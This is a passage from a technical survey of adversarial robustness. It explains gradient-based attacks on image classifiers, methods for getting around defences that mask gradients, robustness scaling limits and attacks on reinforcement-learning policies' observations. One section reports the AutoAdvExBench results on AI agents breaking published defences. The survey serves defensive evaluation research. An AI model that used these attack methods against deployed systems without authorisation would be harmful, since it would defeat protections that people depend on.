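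*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for starting conditions from which trained partners fail to work together, even without an adversary. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same total from the same start. If one expects 100 and the other 20, they are probably counting on different plans. The paper's method, DisQ, runs an episode only when the agents' estimates differ by more than a set amount. In most of the configurations tested, the starts DisQ chose led to more failures than those chosen by random testing or a genetic algorithm without it. DisQ needs access to the agents' internal estimates, and because it checks them only at the start, it misses disagreements that arise later in an episode.

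## Finding small image changes that fool classifiers

An adversary attacking an image classifier looks for a change to a picture that makes the label wrong but is too small to alter what a person sees. Because the classifier labels one picture at a time, the adversary does not have to plan a whole game, as it does in Go. Such changes are easy to find for an undefended classifier. A defended classifier is harder to test, because a search may fail either because the classifier is robust or because the search was poor.

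Most of this research uses two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel images of ten kinds of animal or vehicle, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Every pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255. The standard perturbation budget, written ε, lets the adversary change each value by up to 8 in CIFAR-10 and up to 4 in ImageNet.

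The search is a constrained optimisation. Let x be the picture, y its correct label and L the loss, a number that rises as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The adversary looks for the change δ that

maximises L(x + δ, y) while no colour value changes by more than ε.

Adversarial training adjusts the classifier's weights to minimise the worst-case loss, averaged over the training pictures, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Each training step includes a search for the image changes that produce this worst-case loss, so it takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

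### One step along the gradient

An adversary with the weights can calculate the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each colour value increases. The simplest search, the fast gradient sign method, calculates the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient).

Suppose three of the values are 100, 150 and 200, and their gradients are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. With a budget of 8, the new values are 108, 142 and 208. The method uses only the sign of each gradient because each value has its own limit, and changing a value by less than its limit would gain nothing.

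Changing three pixel values slightly has little effect on a classifier, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and small changes to all of them can add up. Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that a picture shows a cat rather than a dog, which is a log-odds of 3, and that moving any one value across its full range would shift the log-odds by 0.05 up or down. Moving one value by 8 out of 255 shifts the log-odds by only 0.0016. Moving every value by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the log-odds, shifts it by 4.8, to −1.8, and the probability of "cat" falls to 14%.

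If the adversary chose each direction by tossing a coin, most of the shifts would cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.09. Random noise of the same size would therefore practically never fool this classifier, while a change chosen using a single gradient calculation does.

### Many steps, restarts and queries

The example assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the step. In a real network it changes along the way, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

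δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient at x + δ)),

where α is the step size and "clip" cuts back any change larger than ε. With a step size of 2 and a budget of 8, a value of 100 can climb to 108 in four steps. It then stays there until its gradient changes sign.

The search can still get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss. Testers therefore start it from a random change within the budget, often restart it from several others, and count the picture as a failure if any run succeeds. They report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. A better search can only lower this figure, so it is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

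An adversary with black-box access cannot see the classifier's gradient, but it can try changes to an image and keep those that bring the classifier's scores closer to an error. Square Attack, for example, does this by recolouring randomly placed squares.

In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four searches into a standard test called AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

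- Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that shortens its steps when progress stalls.
- A second Auto-PGD that aims at particular wrong labels. It uses a loss that stays informative when the classifier is extremely confident, a situation in which the ordinary gradient can shrink to almost nothing.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong label instead of the highest loss within the budget.
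- Square Attack.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. The same paper gives an example of why one search is not enough. A face classifier trained with a method meant to protect the privacy of its training data kept an accuracy of 88.8% under Square Attack but only 0.9% under Auto-PGD. Square Attack cut the accuracy of an undefended classifier of the same design to 0.2%, so the privacy method had evidently made the classifier hard to attack by queries while leaving its gradient useful to attackers.

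AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness. k-Winners-Take-All is a defence that keeps only the most active units in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the picture changes and the gradient less useful for finding adversarial images. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, AutoAttack left this defence with a robust accuracy of 18.5%. One more run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.4%.

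### Defences that only blocked the search

Many published defences turned out to make adversarial images harder to find without eliminating them. An early example is defensive distillation, which trains one network on the output probabilities of another. Its inventors reported that it cut the attack success rate to 0.5%, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used a better loss function to fool networks on 100% of images, with or without the defence.

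A defence can block a gradient search, for example by rounding every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the picture reaches the network. A tiny change to a value of 100 then usually makes no difference, since both values round to 96. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But increasing the value from 100 to 108 makes it round to 112, so the adversary can still change what the network receives.

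An adversary who knows about the rounding can get past it. They apply the rounding when they run the classifier, but calculate the gradient as if the values had passed through unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, also works for many other processing steps that have no useful gradient.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such methods in 2018 to attack defences that had done well against fixed attacks. Researchers concluded that they should evaluate each defence with an adaptive attack, one designed against that defence. But developers did not always do this well. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020 that had all already undergone an adaptive evaluation. A developer who hopes that a defence works has little incentive to keep improving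 the attack after the first version fails.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They note that breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so an attack paper usually breaks eight or more.

AutoAttack automated part of this work. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 defences, and for 48 of them they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 defences and more than 30 for eight. Four published defences near the bottom of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 correctly label 89% to 94% of ordinary pictures but at most 1.35% of attacked ones.

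A defence can pass a fixed test without being more robust, so RobustBench restricts which defences it accepts. It excludes those that use randomness or run an optimisation on each image, since these often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Some random defences, such as randomised smoothing, are different because they come with a robustness certificate. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest robust accuracy found for each defence.

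Those results have already changed the ranking. MeanSparse, which is applied to classifiers after adversarial training, suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals around their averages. This flattens the gradient in somewhat the same way as rounding. The table compares three classifiers with and without MeanSparse. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy before | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
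|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

AutoAttack showed a gain in all three cases, and an adaptive attack using backward pass differentiable approximation removed it each time. These differences are small compared with the large drops in measured robustness in earlier years. But they are as large as the gains the field now makes, so AutoAttack alone can no longer determine which leading classifier is most robust.

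### Robust accuracy in 2026 and its price

The next table gives some of the main entries in the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10, with the lowest robust accuracy known for each.

| Classifier | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with projected gradient descent | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with additional unlabelled pictures | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
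| Larger networks and tuned training | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million synthetic pictures | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

No classifier had beaten the 2024 record by April 2026. After about eight years of work, the best one still fails on more than a quarter of these tiny images when an adversary can change each colour value by up to 3% of its range.

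Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet, even though the budget is half as large. The highest that Bunzel (2026) lists in *VanillaBench* is 62.12%, for a model with an ordinary accuracy of 78.80%. The robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack alone, so an adaptive attack might reduce it.

Bunzel's main concern is the accuracy on ordinary pictures that developers give up. The best classifiers without adversarial training reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, nearly six percentage points above the best robust classifier in the CIFAR-10 table, which makes about 12 times as many errors. The table shows a loss of only about one point because the standard classifier it uses for comparison is old and fairly weak.

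Across all 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average loss against that best result is 12.0 points, and across 30 ImageNet classifiers it is 17.9. Part of this gap is unrelated to robustness, because the best ordinary classifiers use newer designs and, in some cases, far more data. When Bunzel compares each robust classifier with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss falls to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These smaller figures are the better estimate of the loss caused by adversarial training itself, but the larger gap applies to a buyer choosing between the classifiers available today.

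Whether the loss of accuracy on normal pictures is worth it depends on what share of pictures an adversary will attack. Suppose an ordinary classifier is right on 99.5% of normal pictures and no attacked ones, while the robust one is right on 93.68% of normal pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones. The robust classifier then makes fewer errors overall only if adversaries attack more than about 7% of the pictures. A developer who expects fewer attacks would need another reason to choose it, such as errors on attacked pictures doing more harm than errors on normal ones.

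### How far larger models could go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computation would solve the problem. They trained hundreds of classifiers of different sizes, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic pictures each, and fitted a formula to their loss under attack. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Extra terms account for synthetic pictures that look less like real ones.

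The formula has been useful for short extrapolations. It implied that the previous record-holding network had too many weights and too few training pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more pictures, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They also used the formula to choose the settings for their record of 73.71%, which took more than 10^21 operations.

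Extrapolated further, the scaling law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation developers use, because its irreducible loss, E, is well above zero. Even with unlimited perfect training data, getting close to that level would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times what the record classifier used. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

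To find out why the limit was not 100%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best classifier. On average, they labelled about 64% correctly. If we assume they would have labelled all the rest correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted limit.

The team classed 727 of the attacked pictures as invalid because they no longer fitted their original label. These pictures either showed nothing clear or seemed to show something else. One attack changed a picture of a horse so much that people no longer saw a horse. A classifier that relabels such a picture has not failed in any useful sense. Without the invalid pictures, the classifier's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and human accuracy to 96.5%.

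For about 7% of the test set, a change within the budget of 8 can alter the correct label, which the budget was supposed to prevent. The problem grows as classifiers become more robust. Changes that look like noise can fool a weak classifier, but the search has to move towards changes that also mean something to people when the classifier is robust.

The forecast's figure of 10^30 extends a curve across nine orders of magnitude, using one family of networks and one style of training, so a better training method could make it irrelevant. The forecast's limit near 90% has some independent support from the human test, but that test had only three participants, all from the research team, and they also made errors on the unaltered versions of these blurry pictures. The attacks were designed to fool the classifier, so the participants' score doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack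 aimed at people.

Nothing since then has contradicted the forecast. No entry on the April 2026 leaderboard beats the 2024 record. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) also found slow gains from scale across 36 vision models. Ten times as much training data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. But those attacks used masks, blur and style changes instead of an optimised search, so they test the forecast only indirectly.

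A classifier that reached 90% might still not see as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched an image generator for pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example where one chose "lion" and the other "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

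Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about 50% of the time on the pictures built from its disagreements with the other classifiers, while the majority view of other people matched them about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because whenever two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with any given person. But their similar scores show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others.

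A fairer comparison tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### AI agents as attackers

An adaptive attack used to require an expert to read a defence's code and work out how to get past it. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether AI agents can do this. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions within the perturbation budget. The agent breaks the defence if the classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures falls below half its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

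The benchmark has two parts. The first contains 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten so that students can follow them easily. The second contains 51 implementations of published defences in the researchers' original code, which is often disorganised and poorly documented.

In the conference version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences, which are research code. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises, 75% and 79%, but Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 30%.

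An earlier version of the study recorded where the attacks went wrong. The agents worked in the same four stages as a human expert:

1. Get the defended classifier to run on a picture.
2. Make every part of it differentiable, so that it has a gradient.
3. Try a single gradient step, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to a search of many steps.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best agent on real code at the time, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. In 29 of its 40 failures, it never got as far as altering an image. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked.

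The agents failed to break those 16 defences because the code was old, which is not evidence that the defences are robust. An expert who remembers the old library might break them in an afternoon. The attempts also cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. A low success rate at that price is weak evidence of robustness, since an attacker could afford hundreds more attempts.

Carlini and colleagues gave agents the papers describing published attacks on some of these defences, but this made no significant difference. There seems to be no published score for 2026 models. Current agents can probably break well over 37%, since the success rate on real code more than doubled from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4.

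### How the choice of search changes the result

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) studies attacks that limit the total change across the whole picture. These attacks tend to make large changes to a few values. The researchers added a cap on the change to any single value and compared two ways of enforcing it. Applying the cap at every step succeeded on up to 88 percentage points more of the pictures than running the attack without the cap and trimming the result. A search that meets the cap early can spread its changes over more values, while trimming at the end discards any change above the cap.

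In one ImageNet test, the capped search fooled a classifier on 67.25% of pictures and the uncapped search on 63.50%. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some changes that would have fooled the classifier.

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, compared search methods on a larger scale. Their program renders scenes from a list of settings, such as the position of the light or the shape of a chair, rather than altering existing pictures. It also produces the correct answer for each scene. The adversary searches for settings that maximize a vision model's error. It has only black-box access, so each query requires rendering a scene and running the model on it.

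They used this program for three tasks: marking which pixels belong to a chair, locating the joints of a human body, and estimating which way a surface faces at each pixel. In the surface task, a model with ordinary training had a median error of 0.9 degrees. The worst of a million random scenes gave an error of about 8 degrees, averaged over five such models, while a search with the same number of queries found errors of about 43 degrees.

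If a million random scenes produced no error above, say, 20 degrees, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the probability of such an error, but the search shows that scenes with such errors exist.

Nugent and Deng also compared ordinary training on random scenes with giving harder scenes more weight, learning only from the hardest 5% of each random batch, and their own method, Simple-PAT. Simple-PAT is a form of adversarial training that searches for difficult scenes throughout training. The table shows the largest loss each search found in the simpler chair task, averaged over five models per training method. A loss of 0.01 means the model gives the right answer a probability of about 99% at a typical pixel, and a loss of 4.5 means about 1%.

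| Search, one million queries | Ordinary training | Harder scenes weighted | Hardest 5% only | Simple-PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 0.567 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 0.383 |
| DIRECT-L | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.648 | 0.580 |
| CMA-ES | 4.52 | 2.99 | 3.58 | 0.072 |
| TuRBO | 4.44 | 3.05 | 3.42 | 1.71 |
| All searches, with failures shared between models | 4.78 | 3.21 | 3.72 | 2.16 |

The ranking of the training methods depends on which search is used to test them. With random scenes, learning from the hardest 5% looks safest. With DIRECT-L, which divides the space of settings into boxes and tests their centres, ordinary training looks almost perfect. With CMA-ES, which repeatedly samples settings and shifts the next sample towards the worst ones, ordinary training looks the worst and Simple-PAT looks excellent.

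But Simple-PAT's training scenes came from a weaker version of CMA-ES, so CMA-ES was a poor test of it. TuRBO builds a statistical model of the loss and looks for worse scenes near the worst one so far. It found a loss about 24 times as high, much as new adversaries beat the retrained Go programs. Across all the searches, Simple-PAT is still the best of the four.

The number of queries matters too. Nugent and Deng varied it from a thousand to a million per search. In three of the four sets of scenes, the training methods were hard to tell apart under weak attacks, and Simple-PAT's advantage appeared only as the attacks got stronger. In the simpler chair task, Simple-PAT was ahead from the start, but its worst loss rose steeply once the attacks were strong enough, so testing only with a smaller budget would have overestimated how well it holds up.

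By the last quarter of the budget, the ratio between Simple-PAT and the next-best method was changing by less than 1%, so the comparison is fairly stable. The searches may still not have found the worst scenes. Nugent and Deng prove that for any number of queries, there can be a model whose worst failures all lie in places the search has not tried.

The design of the scenes can also make failures harder to find. In an early version of the chair task, a scrambling formula set each object's colour from its position and other settings, so moving a chair slightly could change its colour completely. This makes it hard to improve a scene in small steps, much as a defence that rounds colour values makes gradient search hard. Searches aimed directly at the Simple-PAT models found an average worst loss of 1.13, but scenes that had defeated other models raised it to 3.11. Once the colours no longer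 depended on position, the two figures were much closer, at 1.77 and 2.16.

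## Altering what a game or robot policy observes

Unlike an image classifier, a policy acts many times in an episode, and each action affects what it observes next. Altering one observation may make no difference, so an adversary has to choose when to alter observations as well as how. In the video game Pong, for example, an altered frame hardly matters while the ball is moving away from the policy's paddle, but a few altered frames just before the ball arrives can make the policy lose the point.

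In 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method against policies that play Atari video games. The same year, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues let the adversary act at only some of the time steps. They also planned series of altered pictures to lure the policy into a chosen situation.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, tested an adversary that could change each pixel value by only one level out of 255, using ten gradient steps per picture. Under this attack, a Pong policy that had won every game 21–0 lost every game 0–21. The average score fell from 34 to zero in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in Bank Heist. The attack treats each picture as a separate classification problem and tries to change the label, which is the policy's preferred action.

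### The best adversary solves a decision problem

Zhang and colleagues also formalized the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The world is in a true state s, such as a car's actual position. The adversary shows the policy a false state ŝ, chosen from a set B(s) of states close to s. The policy picks its action based on ŝ, but the outcome of that action depends on s. For example, a car with a false position reading may steer into a wall.

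Suppose the policy π is fixed. The lowest expected return that any adversary can force from state s, written V(s), satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where p gives the probability of each next state s′, R is the policy's reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The false state appears only in π, because it affects only the choice of action.

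This is the standard equation of reinforcement learning with a minimum in place of the maximum. For the adversary, the policy is part of the environment. The adversary observes the true state, its action is the false observation, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. A computer can solve the equation exactly if the problem is small. For larger problems, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train a neural network to play the adversary, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The network outputs a change to each sensor reading, and the method cuts back any change that exceeds the perturbation budget. The adversary has to observe the true state and run the policy for many episodes, but it doesn't need the policy's weights or gradients.

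A policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. Zhang and colleagues computed the best route through a small grid with a goal and several traps, and stored it in a table. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one cell repeatedly led the agent into a trap. The table gave the best move for every true position but could not account for errors in the observed one. A policy with eight internal memory states, which could compare each observation with earlier ones, almost eliminated the effect of the same adversary.

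### Why planning finds larger losses

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork where it normally turns left and earns 10 points. A false observation could send it straight on into a dead end, where it earns nothing, or right, along the edge of a drop. With no further false observations, the robot would walk along the edge safely and earn 8. An adversary that considers only the current step would therefore choose the dead end. An adversary that plans ahead would choose the edge, because a second false observation there would send the robot over it, for a loss of 100.

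Some step-by-step attacks do consider later rewards. They use a critic, a network that estimates the total reward after each action, and choose the observation that leads the policy to take the action with the lowest estimate. But the critic usually estimates reward as if the attack stopped after the present step, so even a perfect critic would rate the edge at 8.

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for moving forward. The adversary could change each of its 17 normalised sensor readings by up to 0.15. The average return of an unprotected policy was

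- 7,117 without an attack,
- 5,486 with random noise,
- 1,836 under an attack that changes the action as much as possible at each step,
- 489 under Robust Sarsa, an attack that trains its own critic for the fixed policy,
- −660 under the learned adversary.

The best step-by-step attack nearly stopped the runner, while the learned adversary made it run backwards. The researchers trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each policy and reported the most damaging one.

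### Choosing a direction in action space

Training an adversary to choose a change to every sensor reading is practical for a robot with 17 readings, but much harder when the policy observes whole images. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reduces the size of the search. A false observation can affect the episode only by changing the probabilities of the policy's actions, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. The adversary therefore learns in which direction to push those probabilities. A gradient attack then searches for the image within the perturbation budget that pushes them furthest in that direction.

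Only the choice of direction requires reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues prove that this restricted search still includes an optimal adversary, because at least one of the best adversaries always pushes as far as the budget allows in some direction. The proof assumes that the second step finds the furthest push, but a gradient attack may not find it. The method also needs the policy's weights, unlike the adversary of Zhang and colleagues.

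Later tests support the idea mainly for policies that observe many readings. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ran both adversaries against unprotected policies. For Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 sensor readings, the return fell from 5,381 to −3,107 when the adversary chose a direction first, and to −1,398 when it chose the readings directly. For Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 readings, the direct adversary did more damage, cutting the return to 79, compared with 823 for the other adversary.

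### Training policies to withstand false observations

Adversarial training, the obvious defence, can severely reduce a policy's performance. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps, the policy's return on Hopper fell from 3,168 to 174 even in episodes without an attack.

They had more success with a penalty on changes in behaviour. During training, the method estimates how much the policy's action could change within the budget and penalises large changes. The justification is a theorem that the loss of return under the best adversary is at most

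α × (the largest change in action probabilities within the budget), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (the largest reward in one step).

The theorem explains why the penalty should help, but it guarantees little in practice. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, while α is 19,802. The bound is therefore informative only if no false observation changes the action probabilities by more than about 0.5%.

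Another defence is alternating training, in which the policy and the adversary train in turn, as in the nine-round defence of KataGo. This requires extra episodes to train the adversary. Radial trains on a worst-case version of the usual loss, and WocaR trains an additional network to estimate the worst-case return.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, estimate that return from ordinary training episodes instead. Their method, Advis, first computes limits on the policy's output for all observations within the budget. It then constructs a pessimistic policy that gives good actions the lowest probability these limits allow and bad actions the highest. Finally, it reweights each recorded episode by the product, over its steps, of

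(probability of the action under the pessimistic policy) / (its probability when recorded).

This is importance sampling, as in the estimates of crash rates, but here the reweighting makes ordinary recorded episodes represent attacked ones. The weights can become extreme. If an attack halves the probability of the recorded action at each of ten steps, the weight falls to about one in a thousand. Advis therefore works with short stretches of an episode and increases the budget gradually during training. With batches of similar size, its training took about three quarters as long as training with the penalty on changed actions.

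The table gives average returns for HalfCheetah with a budget of 0.15. "Worst" is the lowest return under any of the attacks tried.

| Training method | Ordinary, Andam and colleagues | Worst, Andam and colleagues | Ordinary, Li and colleagues | Worst, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 5,048 | −213 |
| Penalty on changed actions | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,780 | 1,443 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,739 | 1,327 |
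| WocaR | 5,666 | −89 | 4,723 | 2,270 |
| Alternating training | 5,401 | 343 | – | – |
| Alternating training, direction chosen first | 4,294 | 1,934 | – | – |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | – | – |
| Worst-case return only | – | – | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| BARPO | – | – | 4,837 | 3,181 |

Returns from the two papers are not directly comparable, but WocaR is the weakest defence in one paper and the best of the three older ones in the other. Andam and colleagues rewrote every method in a new software library and reported the best settings they found for each, while Li and colleagues ran the original code for the older defences and reported the median of 17 training runs. A defence's score evidently depends heavily on its implementation and tuning. Advis's lead over Radial is too small to mean much, since both returns have standard deviations of more than 500.

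In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a policy with memory did better still when combined with alternating training and the penalty. Its ordinary return was 6,157 and its worst return was 4,806. Memory alone did not help, since a policy with memory but no defence had a worst return of −886.

### How many adversaries a test needs

Andam and colleagues tested each defence against 2,328 learned attackers. They trained 1,896 of these for two million steps each, the same number they used to train the policy under attack. Testing one defence therefore took about 1,900 times as many steps as training the policy. Testing all six defences on one task took about 8,300 processor-hours.

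Their results suggest that smaller tests can be misleading. They ran 432 versions of the direction-first adversary against each of six defences and picked out the 5% that did the most damage. The most damaging settings mostly differed from one defence to another. A developer who reuses settings that worked against an older defence may therefore find no failures and conclude that the new one is robust.

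Even this test probably overestimates robustness a little. The researchers chose each defence's settings using the same attackers that produced its final score. The planning adversaries were also far from optimal. Across six defences and three tasks, Robust Sarsa, which attacks step by step, did the most damage in 10 of the 18 cases. An optimal planning adversary would do at least as much damage as any other attack within the budget, so training had not produced one in those cases.

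Which defence is better also depends on how much effort an attacker can make. For the walking robot Walker2d, a policy trained with the penalty on changed actions had a worst return of 401, compared with 2,155 for Advis. But when Andam and colleagues averaged over more than the most damaging 2% of attackers, the policy trained with the penalty had the higher average return. Someone who picks settings at random would need about 50 attempts on average to find an attacker in that 2%. Advis also had a lower ordinary return on this task, 4,627 compared with 6,129 for the penalty, so a developer who expects only casual attackers might reasonably prefer the penalty.

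### The conflict with ordinary return

Li and colleagues studied this loss of ordinary return. Training only for the worst-case return reduced ordinary return by 32% for Hopper, 72% for HalfCheetah, and amounts in between for Walker2d and Ant. But the training also made the policies more robust. Ant's worst return rose from −3,107 to 1,648, almost the same as its new ordinary return of 1,709.

They argue that the two aims need not conflict in principle. If no permitted false observation changes which action is best, one policy can be optimal both with and without an adversary. Training can still get stuck at a cautious policy with a low return, because a very strong adversary makes most changes to the policy look bad, including those that would eventually lead to a better one. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies got stuck this way.

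BARPO combines some ordinary training with a milder adversary, which tries to change the policy's action as much as possible instead of minimising its return. In the table, BARPO lowers HalfCheetah's ordinary return by about 4% and raises its worst return from −213 to 3,181. This suggests that much of the earlier loss came from the training method.

But the assumption behind the theory doesn't always hold. Suppose a car must brake if it is one metre from a wall but may drive on if it is two metres away, and its sensor can be wrong by a metre. A policy that uses only the current reading will either brake too often or sometimes hit the wall, however well it is trained. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, no policy without memory is best from every state. Memory or a better sensor may help in such cases.

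Robust training doesn't always reduce ordinary return. In one of their experiments, the penalty on changed actions raised a simulated humanoid's ordinary return from 5,271 to 6,624.

### Robots that share a floor

When several robots share a space, misleading one can block the others. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) placed four simulated robots on an eight-by-eight grid. All used the same policy, and each saw only the 25 cells around it. Without an attack, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals in time. An attack that changed every observation with a single gradient step reduced this to 2.5%, or three robots out of 120.

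Ahmed first defended the policy by training it on attacked examples with the penalty on changed actions, and keeping the version that did best under attack. This raised success in the worst of 21 attack settings to 59.2%. Further training to keep the preferred action stable under random noise raised this to an average of 77.5% over three training runs. Success without an attack stayed within one percentage point of the original.

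To check these results, Ahmed repeated the ten-step gradient attack from five random starting points and reported the lowest of the five success rates. Success was 3 to 8 percentage points lower than with a single start, and the policies ranked in the same order. At a budget of 0.20, the unprotected policy succeeded 72.5% of the time and the two defended ones 79.2% and 82.5%.

This recheck offers limited reassurance because it leaves out the more damaging attack. The ten-step attack left the unprotected policy at 72.5%, while one gradient step with the same budget had left it at 2.5%. More steps should normally make an attack stronger, but both attacks are designed to change each robot's next action, and the change that does this best may not be the one that jams the team. Ahmed also did not train an adversary to stop the robots from reaching their goals, so the true worst case for the defended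 policies could be well below 77.5%.

### Whether such errors would occur

A common objection is that these perturbations may never happen in deployment. The adversary has to know the true state and alter the readings throughout an episode, and someone with that much control over a robot could probably cause a crash more easily. Li and colleagues describe strong malicious attacks as comparatively rare in real applications. Ordinary noise is also much less harmful; under random noise, HalfCheetah's return was 5,486.

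Gross and colleagues, the developers of Gimitest, argue that the attacks expose a real weakness, because crafted changes and random noise both reveal a policy's sensitivity to particular inputs. If a landing spacecraft's altitude reading is too high, it will fire its engines too late, whether an attacker or a broken sensor caused the error. This supports using adversaries to find faults, but it does not show that the faults are likely to matter.

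The other reply is that the adversary represents sensor faults. Ahmed gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensor registers an obstacle that isn't there. If a manufacturer can guarantee that sensor errors stay within the adversary's budget, no pattern of errors can reduce the average return more than the best adversary would. This limit applies even to the persistent errors that adaptive stress testing tends to miss. But it holds only for the best adversary, and training may find only a weaker one.

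The worst case also doesn't show how likely failure is. Sensor faults don't occur only when the robot is most vulnerable, so their average effect may be much closer to that of random noise. In tests on HalfCheetah by Zhang and colleagues, the penalty on changed actions greatly improved the worst case but reduced the return under random noise from 5,486 to 3,619. A developer who expects only random errors of that size would do better without the penalty.

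## Proving that no failure exists, or bounding its rate

If a search finds no failure, a better search still might, but a proof can rule out failure on every input in a region, even if the region contains infinitely many. Researchers can now produce such proofs for many small and medium-sized neural networks. For larger networks, they often have to rely on statistical estimates, only some of which come with a guarantee.

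### Turning a network into a constraint problem

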